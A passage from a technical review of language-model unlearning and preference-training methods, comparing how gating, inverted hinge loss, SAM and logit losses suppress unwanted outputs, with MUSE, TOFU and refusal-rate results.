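Luo and colleagues also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. On held-out unsafe prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, which would mean that DPO with SAM produced three more refusals than DPO alone. Adding SAM to filtering by similarity score had a larger effect, raising the refusal rate from 78.5% to 87.7%.

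The theory gets the direction right, but the correction seems too small to explain the measured gains. The best value of ρ for Pythia was 10⁻⁴. Even if the feature vector has a length of 100, a change of that size in W can't move any logit by more than 0.01. In the tea example, the logit of "cup" would then rise by 0.599 instead of 0.600.

### Redirecting probability or slowing it down

The methods differ most clearly in what they do to the other tokens in the context where suppression takes place.

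| Method | Effect on competitors in that context | Main protection elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gate or cooling weight | Same path, more slowly | Smaller updates, and relatively more weight on preferred text |
| Likelihood term on good text | None, unless the good text shares the context | Direct support for the chosen text |
| Inverted hinge loss | Sends more probability to the strongest competitor | Smaller updates once the token is unlikely |
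| Original predictions with the token removed | Restores the original shares | Updates stop at the target |
| Selecting words | None for the selected words | No direct push on ordinary words |
| Loss on the raw logit | Keeps the original shares if features stay fixed | Updates fade as the logit falls |
| SAM on the output matrix | Sends slightly less to the top competitor | The same correction in every training context |

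Preserving the competing tokens' shares of probability isn't enough to protect a model. Without a retain loss, Zhou and colleagues' method scored zero on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep in both MUSE tasks, even though it lowers only the target logits and trains on the general words. Gradient ascent and NPO also scored zero. On long texts, damage spread through shared weights seems to matter more than squeezing at the output.

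### When the unwanted output survives

A method that does less damage can also fail to remove the text it was supposed to remove. The next table shows results from Zhou and colleagues on the MUSE news task, where all four unlearning methods used a retain loss.

| Model | Reproducing the articles | Answering questions about them | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 |
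| Retrained without the articles | 19.8 | 31.7 | 55.3 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 21.2 | 5.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Selected words with the logit loss | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 |

Selecting words kept barely more knowledge than NPO, and it left the model much better than NPO did at answering questions about the removed articles. Gradient difference removed the articles from the model but also removed nearly all its other knowledge.

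The inverted hinge loss can also be too weak, especially when training changes only small added matrices (LoRA) and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, a 1.3-billion-parameter model still correctly predicted 44.6% of the memorised tokens after 20 epochs, compared with about 30% after full training. Cha and colleagues sped up the forgetting by starting the added matrices from the weights most important to the forget set.

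In preference training, a strong gate can make rejected responses more likely instead of suppressing them. When Mouiche and Bahi combined extra fine-tuning with the tenth-percentile gate on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the rejected responses rose by 2.17, making a typical rejected response almost nine times as likely as before. They attribute such increases to the positive updates, which also raise the probability of similar rejected text once the gate has weakened the updates that suppress it.

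Training for longer is risky. On TOFU, models trained with the faster version of the inverted hinge loss sometimes reached the forget quality of a retrained model and then moved away from it. Cha and colleagues note that in practice trainers have no retrained model to compare with, so they can't easily tell when to stop.
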